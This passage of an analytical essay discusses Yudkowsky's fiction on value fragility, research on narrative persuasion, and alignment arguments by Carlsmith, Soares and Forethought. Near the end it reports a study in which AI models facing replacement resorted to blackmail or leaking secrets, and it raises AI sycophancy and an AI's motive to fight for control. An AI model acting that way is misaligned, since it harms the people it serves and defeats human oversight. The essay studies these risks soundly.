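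Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined a different set of 14 studies and got a more precise result. Stories had an advantage of 0.14 immediately and 0.16 at follow-ups an average of two months later. This advantage came from attitudes and intentions. For beliefs, the immediate difference was only 0.02. In the studies that used fictional stories, the advantage was 0.07 at first and 0.08 later, too small to distinguish from zero. Almost all the studies were about health, however, so they are only indirect evidence of how people respond to moral philosophy.

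In some of this research, stories compare less well with statistics than with other messages. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health communication, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories increased both intentions to act and the sense of risk. The two studies disagree with Oschatz and Marker on some points, but none of the three gives much reason to expect stories to be especially good at changing beliefs.

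Many psychologists hold a theory that would support the anonymous reader's fear of manipulation. They think that people absorbed in a story, a state they call transportation, stop producing counterarguments. Oschatz and Marker found that stories did produce more transportation, but it accounted for only about 0.01 of their immediate advantage and had no detectable role later. Only some of the studies measured transportation, so this is weak evidence against the theory, but it is a reason not to assume that readers moved by a story have stopped judging what it says.

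Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they attract an audience. In most experiments, researchers assign the material, so the results don't capture this advantage. It could matter a great deal for Yudkowsky, because far more people would probably finish a novella about baby-eating aliens than all the earlier posts in which he made his full case for value fragility.

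### A rescued girl and a philosophical argument

The experiments closest to the 2009 dispute compared stories directly with philosophical arguments. Schwitzgebel, McVey and May ran four of these, reported in *Engaging Charitable Giving* (2022). In one, which Schwitzgebel describes in *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments* (2022), some participants read about Mamtha, a ten-year-old girl in India whose family worked in a sand mine to pay off a growing debt. A charity helped free them, and Mamtha went back to school. Other participants read an argument, modelled on the philosopher Peter Singer's, that people have a duty to prevent suffering when they can do so without giving up anything nearly as important. A third group read both, and a fourth read a passage from a school physics textbook.

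Everyone then had a 10% chance of winning $10 and could promise part of it to charity. Those who read the physics passage or only the argument promised about $4. Those who read Mamtha's story promised about $5, whether or not they had also read the argument. The extra dollar is fairly weak evidence of generosity, because with a 10% chance of winning, promising it costs only ten cents on average.

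The comparison also tests particular texts more than it tests stories and arguments in general. The researchers read roughly 200 stories on charities' websites and chose four for their experiments. Kyle Thompson, commenting on *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments*, pointed out that the argument addresses the reader as "you" and can feel like a scolding, while the story ends with a rescue. The story also makes it clear that a charity achieved something. Because Mamtha's story is true, that is a legitimate reason to donate. A story about an invented girl could be just as moving, but her rescue would not be evidence that any real charity works.

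Better arguments have since done about as well. In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) had already raised donations with an argument based on Singer's, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of an emotional appeal with a picture of a needy child. For a more recent paper, *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, Schwitzgebel, Kirstan Brodie and two colleagues collected 90 arguments and first tested five that looked especially promising. Among 2,161 participants, people who read one of the five gave about $1 more than a control group, about the same gain as Mamtha's story had produced.

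The researchers then gave 8,982 people one argument each from the full set. The most effective arguments mentioned children, described specific results of donating, or stressed that a small cost could bring a large benefit. Answering objections made less difference. Yudkowsky claimed that stories help by bringing readers closer to near mode. These results fit his emphasis on the concrete, but they suggest that an essay can be concrete without a plot.

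None of the donation experiments shows that people who gave more had better reasons for giving. If Yvain's imaginary sweatshop novel increased donations, it would count as effective by the same measure, even if the money went to a campaign that left the workers worse off.

### Fiction about AI and imagined utopias

These averages are a poor guide to fiction about AI or the distant future. Most of the stories concerned health or prejudice, and the nearest match in Rahmani and colleagues' sample is a study of how dystopian films such as *The Hunger Games* affect political attitudes. People usually know something about vaccines or immigrants before they see a film about them, but they have no experience of superintelligence. A story may therefore supply most of what they imagine about it, which could make the story's influence stronger.

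Readers may also forget that they learned something from a story. De Smedt and De Cruz describe an experiment in which people read stories containing invented facts and afterwards claimed to have known them all along. This is close to what Yudkowsky called generalizing from fictional evidence. If stories about AI raise people's sense of risk, as environmental stories do, they would improve the judgment only of people who had underestimated it. Measuring that improvement would require an experiment on AI stories, with a control group and an independent estimate of the risk.

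*Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports a survey testing whether imagined good worlds attract people. Karnofsky collected utopias from existing writings, added some of his own and asked several hundred people to rate the most appealing ones. None averaged 4 or higher on a five-point scale. In the highest-rated utopia, people could do whatever they wanted as long as they didn't interfere with others, and everyone could afford whatever they wanted. A utopia built around government scored very poorly, although the respondents were overwhelmingly left-wing.

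Karnofsky thinks utopias tend to sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because a specific picture suits only some people, and alien because readers miss things about their own lives that they can't easily name. A vaguer utopia avoids some of these problems but is hard to picture. He adds that a description of today's world might have horrified most people a thousand years ago, though today's world is probably much better than theirs.

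If Karnofsky is right, a reader's dislike of a fictional future is weak evidence that the future lacks something valuable. Stephen Grass's Mars and the world of the Normal Ending would both have put some readers off however good they were. Karnofsky quotes the Savage in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who claims "the right to be unhappy". The pilot makes much the same claim when Huygens burns. These claims may move readers partly because almost any painless world sounds dull to people who don't live in it.

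The survey can't establish this explanation, however. Its respondents rated descriptions, and a novelist has more room to make a strange world attractive. Many people could also like a particular utopia even if the average rating is below 4, as many of Yudkowsky's commenters liked the one on Mars.

### Why comment threads are weak evidence

None of these experiments measured readers of Yudkowsky's two stories. The record of how people responded to them consists mainly of comments, which come only from readers who chose to write. Suppose that a proportion *p* of readers prefer the Normal Ending and that they are *r* times as likely to comment as everyone else. Their share of the commenters will be

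*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*).

People often comment because they disagree with an author, so the popularity of the Normal Ending in the comments could come from a vocal minority. If only a fifth of readers prefer that ending but are five times as likely as other readers to comment, they will make up 56% of commenters. The comments could also reflect what most readers thought, and the threads offer no way to tell.

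The comments are even worse evidence of persuasion. Nobody recorded what the commenters believed before they started reading, and many had been following Yudkowsky's arguments for months. They could also read each other's comments and his replies between chapters. Even someone who sincerely reports that the novella changed their mind may be wrong about the cause. People can mistake an invented fact for something they already knew, so they can presumably also misjudge where an opinion came from.

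The threads are much more useful as a collection of arguments. The strength of Tyrrell's complaint that nobody had shown the alteration to be worse than 15 billion deaths doesn't depend on how many readers shared it. To find out whether the novella persuades people, researchers could randomly assign some to read it, some a plain essay making the same points, and some an unrelated story. They could give another group a version in which the Super Happy People arrive before the Babyeaters, and then ask everyone whether humanity should accept the offer.

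## How well the imagined worlds fit the fragility thesis

An experiment like that would show whether the novella persuades people, but not whether the imagined worlds fit Yudkowsky's claim at the time that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless detailed human values shape it. He wrote *Three Worlds Collide* to illustrate metaethics, a different subject, so its aliens didn't have to fit the claim, and they mostly don't.

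### Is anything of worth left?

| World | Difference from present human values | How strongly anyone optimizes it | Value that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's paradise | Only happiness counts, within 107 precautions; consent and existing attachments don't | Very strongly but briefly, by a superintelligence that then shuts down | Health, long life, meaningful work and love with new partners; families stay apart for decades |
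| The Babyeaters | Eating sentient children is the centre of morality, and mercy is wrong | Moderately, by a technological species without a superintelligence | Friendship, honour, science and art among the adults, beside mass suffering |
| The Super Happy People | Pain has no place, nor do lies or fiction | Strongly, by a fast-thinking species that redesigns itself and spreads quickly | Joy, kindness, friendship and curiosity |
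| The altered humans | No bodily pain, embarrassment or romantic trouble; a duty to eat infants before they become sentient; a new alien emotion | Through a single redesign, by aliens who give some weight to what humans want | Probably art, stories and love, though the novella stops before showing them |

The paradise on Mars comes from the kind of machine that worried Yudkowsky, a superintelligence whose goal is almost right. But the AI soon shuts down, and people with unaltered minds decide what happens next, together with the partners it made for them. So human values will shape most of that future. The 90% rule, which readers mocked as a safeguard, stops the AI from spending the next billion years making the galaxy happier by its own standard. The story therefore never shows the future that a permanent version of this AI would have built.

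One commenter thought people tolerated the Mars world because humans settle for what is good enough rather than optimizing. This world offers survival, self-determination, happiness and meaningful goals, none of which a universe of paperclips offers.

*The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* rules out working AI at the start, so the novella has no tireless optimizer. The Babyeaters' world also doesn't match the prediction of a future with "almost nothing of worth." It contains a great deal of worth but, in Yudkowsky's view, even more suffering, so he would prefer a lifeless universe. The prediction describes an empty place, where nobody would gain or lose much if it disappeared. The Babyeaters' world is instead worse than nothing, which is possible only because they share so much with humans, including minds that can suffer.

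The Super Happy People are the hardest case for the claim. They inherited nothing from human morals, yet, as All The Tropes points out, they have friends, create things and explore. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he said "with very high probability", which allows exceptions, and that he made these aliens as nice as he could, so they are no evidence of how often such species evolve. But he could still imagine a good future without any human inheritance, so the interesting question is how rare such futures are.

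The altered humans keep so much of their inheritance that the prediction hardly applies to them. The question in their case is whether other values would disappear along with pain. A commenter on *Three Worlds Decide* thought it was hard to change one human characteristic without changing the whole person, and harder still to improve a civilization that way. The commenter added that stopping the Babyeaters from eating babies would remove the whole basis of their moral action and cooperation. TV Tropes suggests that either ending could seem happy only to people with particular values, and reports that Yudkowsky considers the one with billions of deaths the good one. He evidently thought the alteration would destroy something very important, but the novella doesn't show a future that has lost nearly all value.

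### A worked example with pleasure and novelty

How much a future loses when someone leaves out a value depends on how values combine. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a civilization has ten units of effort to divide between pleasure, *p*, and novelty, *n*. An optimizer that counts only pleasure takes over the decision.

| Pleasure, *p* | Novelty, *n* | Value if it is *p* + *n* | Value if it is *p* × *n* |
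|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The optimizer spends all ten units on pleasure. If value is the sum, this loses nothing, because every split is worth ten. If value is the product, the best split is five units on each, which is worth 25, and the optimizer's choice is worth nothing. Boredom fits the product case for someone who thinks that a pleasure repeated forever has no worth.

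The strength of the optimization matters as well. Start from the even split and move *t* units from novelty to pleasure. The product becomes

(5 + *t*)(5 − *t*) = 25 − *t*².

The loss therefore grows with the square of the distance moved. Moving one unit destroys 4% of the value, moving three destroys 36%, and moving all five destroys all of it. The damage from a wrong goal here depends on the optimizer's strength, ranging from little if it is weak to a ruined future if it is strong.

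A rule can limit the damage even when the goal is wrong. If a rule requires at least two units of novelty, the optimizer chooses eight units of pleasure and two of novelty, which keeps 16 of the possible 25. The 107 precautions in "Failed Utopia #4-2" protect honesty and unaltered minds in this way, but not marriages.

People who disagree about the imagined worlds often disagree about which of the two formulas is closer to the truth. Readers who would accept the Super Happy People's offer may think of pain as one item that humans could subtract, while those who would refuse may think that courage, sympathy and love are worth less in a life where nothing can hurt. Neither story can settle the disagreement, because a scene can show that a value is missing without showing how much the other values depended on it.

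### Carlsmith on extreme optimization

The example also shows why later writers emphasize the strength of the optimizer so much. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks people easily conclude from Yudkowsky's work that "extreme optimization for a slightly-wrong utility function" tends to produce worthless or horrible places. Later that year, he defined value fragility more generally as the claim that if two agents' values would still differ slightly after careful reflection, a future optimized very intensely for one agent's values will, by default, be worth little by the other's.

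Carlsmith says the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for this is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. This version, extremal Goodhart, concerns what happens at the extremes. Among familiar options, a slightly wrong utility function and the true one usually rise and fall together. A powerful optimizer searches a far larger space of options, where this connection may break down. If it does, a high score on the wrong function is no evidence of a high score on the true one, so we should expect the option the optimizer chooses to be about as good as one picked at random. A random arrangement of matter is worthless to humans, so the chosen option would be too.

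The pleasure example contains a small version of this argument. If the civilization starts with no pleasure and ten units of novelty, an optimizer that maximizes only pleasure makes things better at first, because the product of pleasure and novelty rises until the two are equal and then falls. Someone who watched only the first half would have good evidence that the optimizer's goal was reliable.

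Carlsmith doesn't regard the general argument as airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the connection breaks down. He also repeats a point by the researcher Katja Grace, that the minds in "Value is Fragile" differ from humans in rather specific ways, each lacking one value completely. A goal could also be slightly wrong by including every human value but weighing some of them badly.

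In the example, an optimizer that cared about both goods but gave pleasure twice its proper weight would maximize *p*² × *n*. It would spend about 6.7 units on pleasure and 3.3 on novelty. Even under full optimization, the true value would be 22.2, or 89% of the best possible. The formula is very simple, but it shows that changing a value and leaving it out can have very different effects, even when the values multiply.

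Yudkowsky has suggested that most small changes would be disastrous. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he imagines an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and says that value falls off rapidly as the specification mutates. He has also compared a goal system that is 90% right to a telephone number with nine of its ten digits correct, which doesn't reach somebody who is 90% similar to the person you wanted. This is true of telephone numbers because similar numbers belong to unrelated people. Slightly different ideas of kindness, however, usually lead to similar behaviour in ordinary situations. The comparison assumes that goals are more like codes than like ideas such as kindness, which is the point in dispute.

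Carlsmith also thinks the paperclip maximizer has made value fragility look more certain than it is. Paperclips are far from human values, so even an AI that pursued them only weakly would leave little that humans want. The standard picture assumes that the AI cares about only one thing, wants more of it without limit, and cares equally about all future times. But an AI might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources and have little use for the galaxies. For an AI with nearly human values, much more depends on how hard it optimizes and on whether anything makes it stop.

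The Super Happy People show some restraint. They could impose simple pleasure on everyone they meet, but they agree to complicate their own lives for the sake of others. This fits Carlsmith's suggestion that values can vary in more ways than the intelligence behind them. The example of replayed experience in "Value is Fragile" depends on a mind that never shows such restraint.

### Humans who would ruin the future for each other

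The argument from extremal Goodhart applies to humans as well as to machines and aliens. Carlsmith notes that some of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in an experience machine. If they would still think so after reflection, Yudkowsky should regard them much as he regards a paperclip maximizer. The same goes for the commenters who preferred the futures Yudkowsky considers worthless or wanted to accept the Super Happy People's offer.

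Carlsmith gives further examples of people who resemble each other closely but want very different futures. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness minus suffering, might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who want only to minimize suffering, might prefer it empty. Two egoists who are alike in every other way would each want the galaxies for themselves. Classical utilitarians could also split into groups with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each group could consider the others' universe a waste.

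The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to railway lines near San Francisco. The lines share the same track for several stops, so it doesn't matter which train you catch, but then they separate and end in distant towns. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all agree that you should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but they would disagree wildly about how to arrange a galaxy.

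If small differences between people's values are enough to ruin the future, nobody can safely trust anyone else with it. Carlsmith follows this to an absurd conclusion, in which people can't even trust their own later selves, who may have read a book or fallen in love. He says this isn't Yudkowsky's view, and he expects that a great many humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. If he is right, either human values converge a good deal when people reflect, or value is less fragile than the general argument suggests. If differences in values matter less between humans, they could also matter less between humans and some AIs.

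A commenter on an essay by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that working out what one decent human would want on reflection would give the same final answer as doing so for all of humanity. The commenter reasons that most people would want others' wishes to count, and that the universe has far more resources than anyone's selfish desires could use up. This is plausible for many people, but Carlsmith calls such convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He also asks why, if humans' selfish desires have a limit, developers couldn't build AIs whose desires have one too.

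"Three Worlds Collide" has a similar problem. The officers who destroy Huygens and the readers who would accept the aliens' offer are all human, but each group would be appalled by the future the other wants. The officers treat the choice as one between human and alien values, although the people of Huygens might have been divided if asked.

Carlsmith points out that value fragility can also apply to an AI, which might see as little worth in a future run by humans as they would see in one run by the AI. This would give the AI a motive to fight for control. Yudkowsky dramatizes the same symmetry in "Three Worlds Collide", where the alien Lady 3rd is as distressed by an unaltered human future as the pilot is by an altered one, and each side is willing to use force to prevent what the other wants.

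Sharing power might reduce the danger, but Carlsmith has not found a strong argument that it would. If many AIs with different goals divided up the universe, they might fill it with staples and thumbtacks as well as paperclips, and still with nothing humans value. Some people expect advanced agents to merge their goals instead, because each can gain by trading with the others. The Super Happy People's plan to combine three utility functions is such a merger, and the changes it would make to humans horrified much of Earth.

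### Soares on futures built by aliens

In a 2022 essay, Soares directly addresses how good a future built by aliens would be. He recommends "Three Worlds Collide" for its really different alien minds, in contrast to the humans in funny suits found in most science fiction. He expects many real aliens to be about as strange as the novella's, and mentions crystalline creatures and beings whose brains are not separate from their genomes.

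Soares ranks four ways of filling the part of the universe that humanity could reach. A superintelligence that wants what humans would want on reflection comes first, humans without superintelligence second, a randomly chosen alien species that has solved its own problems with AI third, and a misaligned AI built by humans last. He suspects that value drops by a large factor at each step. He calls his estimates rough and unstable, and some of them depend on a theory of consciousness that he doesn't set out.

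He guesses that an alien future would be better than an empty universe but would lose "orders of magnitude" of value compared with one built by unaided humans. He attributes this loss to value fragility. Even a tolerant outlook that includes valuing strange minds has many separate requirements for a good future, and a randomly chosen species is unlikely to have goals that meet them all. He still thinks more aliens would resemble strange siblings than paperclip maximizers, and he would be glad to meet them. This view is milder than the one in "Value is Fragile", since a future without human inheritance can be good in absolute terms and still fall far short of what humans could have achieved.

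He expects aliens to do better than a misaligned AI because they evolved by a process similar to ours and are therefore more likely to care about some of the same things. But he adds that shared values make the outcome more variable as well as better on average. A species that cares about conscious experience can create wonderful experiences or terrible ones, whereas an AI that cares only about molecular shapes will probably create neither.

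The Babyeaters and the Super Happy People both care intensely about other minds, yet the Babyeaters produce the worst lives in the novella and the Super Happy People perhaps the best. On Soares's scale, a universe full of Babyeaters would probably count as a "Weak Dystopia", his term for an outcome worse than an empty universe but well short of the worst possible. A universe of Super Happy People might reach "Pretty Good", which requires lives about as good and meaningful as that of a fairly happy person in 2022, or higher. Mars and Venus in "Failed Utopia #4-2" are too small to place on the scale, because almost everything in their universe is still undecided.

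Soares also considers what humans should do if one alien species is about to wipe out another. He would bargain to protect the victims, but he would not give up any compassion for them to compromise with the aggressors. The Super Happy People largely meet this standard. They agree to eat infants as part of their compromise with the Babyeaters, but only infants who can't yet feel anything, so they concede a ritual without caring any less about children.

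### A utopia that misses most possible value

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a series of essays called *Better Futures* in 2025. In two of them, the philosopher William MacAskill and Forethought researcher Fin Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense eutopia", a future in which people are free and happy and the worst harms of today's world are gone. They argue that even this future might achieve only a small fraction of the value that was possible.

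A future could lose most of its potential value through a single moral mistake. If creating happy people is good, a contented civilization could make such a mistake by leaving nearly all of the galaxies unused. If digital minds matter as much as human ones, it could make one by not giving them good lives. In both cases, the citizens could be flourishing and see nothing wrong.

The pleasure example can show how a future might be wonderful and still miss almost all of its possible value. Let value be *p* × *n*, and let the civilization grow from ten units of effort to 1,000. An optimizer that counts only pleasure, but must keep two units of novelty, puts the other 998 into pleasure. The resulting value is 1,996, about 80 times the maximum of 25 that ten units allowed. But the best split of 1,000 units would be worth 250,000, so the future has reached less than 1% of its potential.

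In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that such a percentage does not describe how life would feel. In a world that scores close to zero, joy, freedom and discoveries would be "entirely real" and could dwarf everything good that has happened so far. This usefully corrects the language of "Value is Fragile", which makes it easy to confuse a future that falls far short of the best with a dead one.

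Forethought's claim also fits "Failed Utopia #4-2" better than the prediction of "almost nothing of worth" does, since Yudkowsky himself would probably have swapped the present world for the one on Mars.

Rafael, a participant in the discussion, doubted that people should aim for the best future. *Better Futures* compares reaching it to sailing to an island, and is pessimistic about anyone arriving. Rafael preferred to think of society as a ship drifting through better and worse waters, and wanted to improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards better ones. Moorhouse hoped that both approaches would lead to similar actions in practice, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power. Rafael answered that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the best outcome.

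Akon's decision looks like a case of this kind. He accepts the Super Happy People's offer, which secures a future that is probably very good but gives up whatever unaltered humans might have become. The officers who overrule him sacrifice 15 billion people to keep that possibility open, though they have no plan for reaching anything better than the life they already have. Anyone who justified their choice by the value of the best possible human future would also have to show that unaltered humans were likely to reach it.

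Moorhouse describes a related disagreement about who should inherit the future. Some people want the future to keep recognisably human values, and might find one run by AI successors empty even if nothing in it was morally offensive. Others think a great future must differ radically from humanity today. Both groups want to prevent obvious catastrophes, but they may disagree profoundly about what should follow. Readers of the novella disagreed in much the same way about the altered humans.

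### Understanding human values and caring about them

In 2009 Yudkowsky could reasonably worry that nobody would manage to write human values down in full. Today's AI models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so nobody has to give them a list. If asked what is wrong with separating Stephen Grass from his family, a current model will mention consent, promises, children and friendship on its own. One objection is that if machines can learn something this complicated, giving an AI human values is not as hard as Yudkowsky supposed.

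The standard reply is that understanding a value is different from caring about it. The AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" already illustrates this difference, since it knows exactly how people would have wanted it to work but has no wish to work that way. Value fragility concerns the goals an AI pursues, and a perfect description of human values in its memory will not change those goals by itself.

Commenters under the story argued about a version of this years before modern chatbots. Will Newsome claimed that a genie able to interpret the literal meaning of a request would also care about its obvious implications, because understanding ordinary speech requires both. wedrifid replied that the two kinds of caring are separate and that an AI could have either. Newsome was right that a machine must model what a speaker means in order to understand speech, and current models do this well. But wedrifid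 was right that a machine can use that understanding for any purpose, including deceiving the speaker.

Experiments on recent AI models show that the distinction matters in practice. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers. Researchers gave the models control of email accounts at fictional companies and let them discover, for example, that an executive planned to replace them. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail or leaking secrets. Some did so after writing in their reasoning that the act was unethical.

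Those models clearly understood the value they were violating. However, the researchers had designed the situations to leave the models few other ways to reach their goals, and knew of no such behaviour in real use. The results show that a model can make a correct moral judgment and still not act on it. The models may still have cared about ethics, just as a person who does wrong under pressure may still have a conscience.

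It can also be hard to tell from conversation how well a model reasons about morality. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse saw no reason why AIs could not engage in genuine moral reasoning, but he took seriously the worry that they might only tell people what they want to hear. Developers can train a skill most easily when they have many agreed answers to check against, but people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. Another participant feared that AIs would become better at making bad ideas sound convincing than at making progress in philosophy. Someone replied that AIs had been fairly good at philosophy and strategy so far.

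The objection still has some force after the reply about caring. An AI that already has accurate concepts of honesty and consent may be easier to train to act on them than one whose programmers must define every term. Carlsmith makes a similar point with an analogy. A gun can fire at many different targets, but people can still aim it. Likewise, a superintelligence could in principle have any goal, but developers may still succeed in giving it a good one. For them to fail, they would have to be bad at aiming, or the target would have to be very small.

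Today's developers are also not aiming at anything like paperclips. Carlsmith considers an AI trained to be helpful, harmless and honest that ends up with slightly odd versions of those ideas. He thinks it is much less clear how much optimization such an AI would need to behave radically differently from one with the right versions.

Caring can also come in degrees. In the example with ten units of effort, an AI that gives pleasure nine times as much weight as novelty maximizes *p*⁹ × *n*. It spends nine units on pleasure and one on novelty, for a true value of 9 out of a possible 25. That is poor, but far better than the zero produced by an AI that understands novelty perfectly and gives it no weight.
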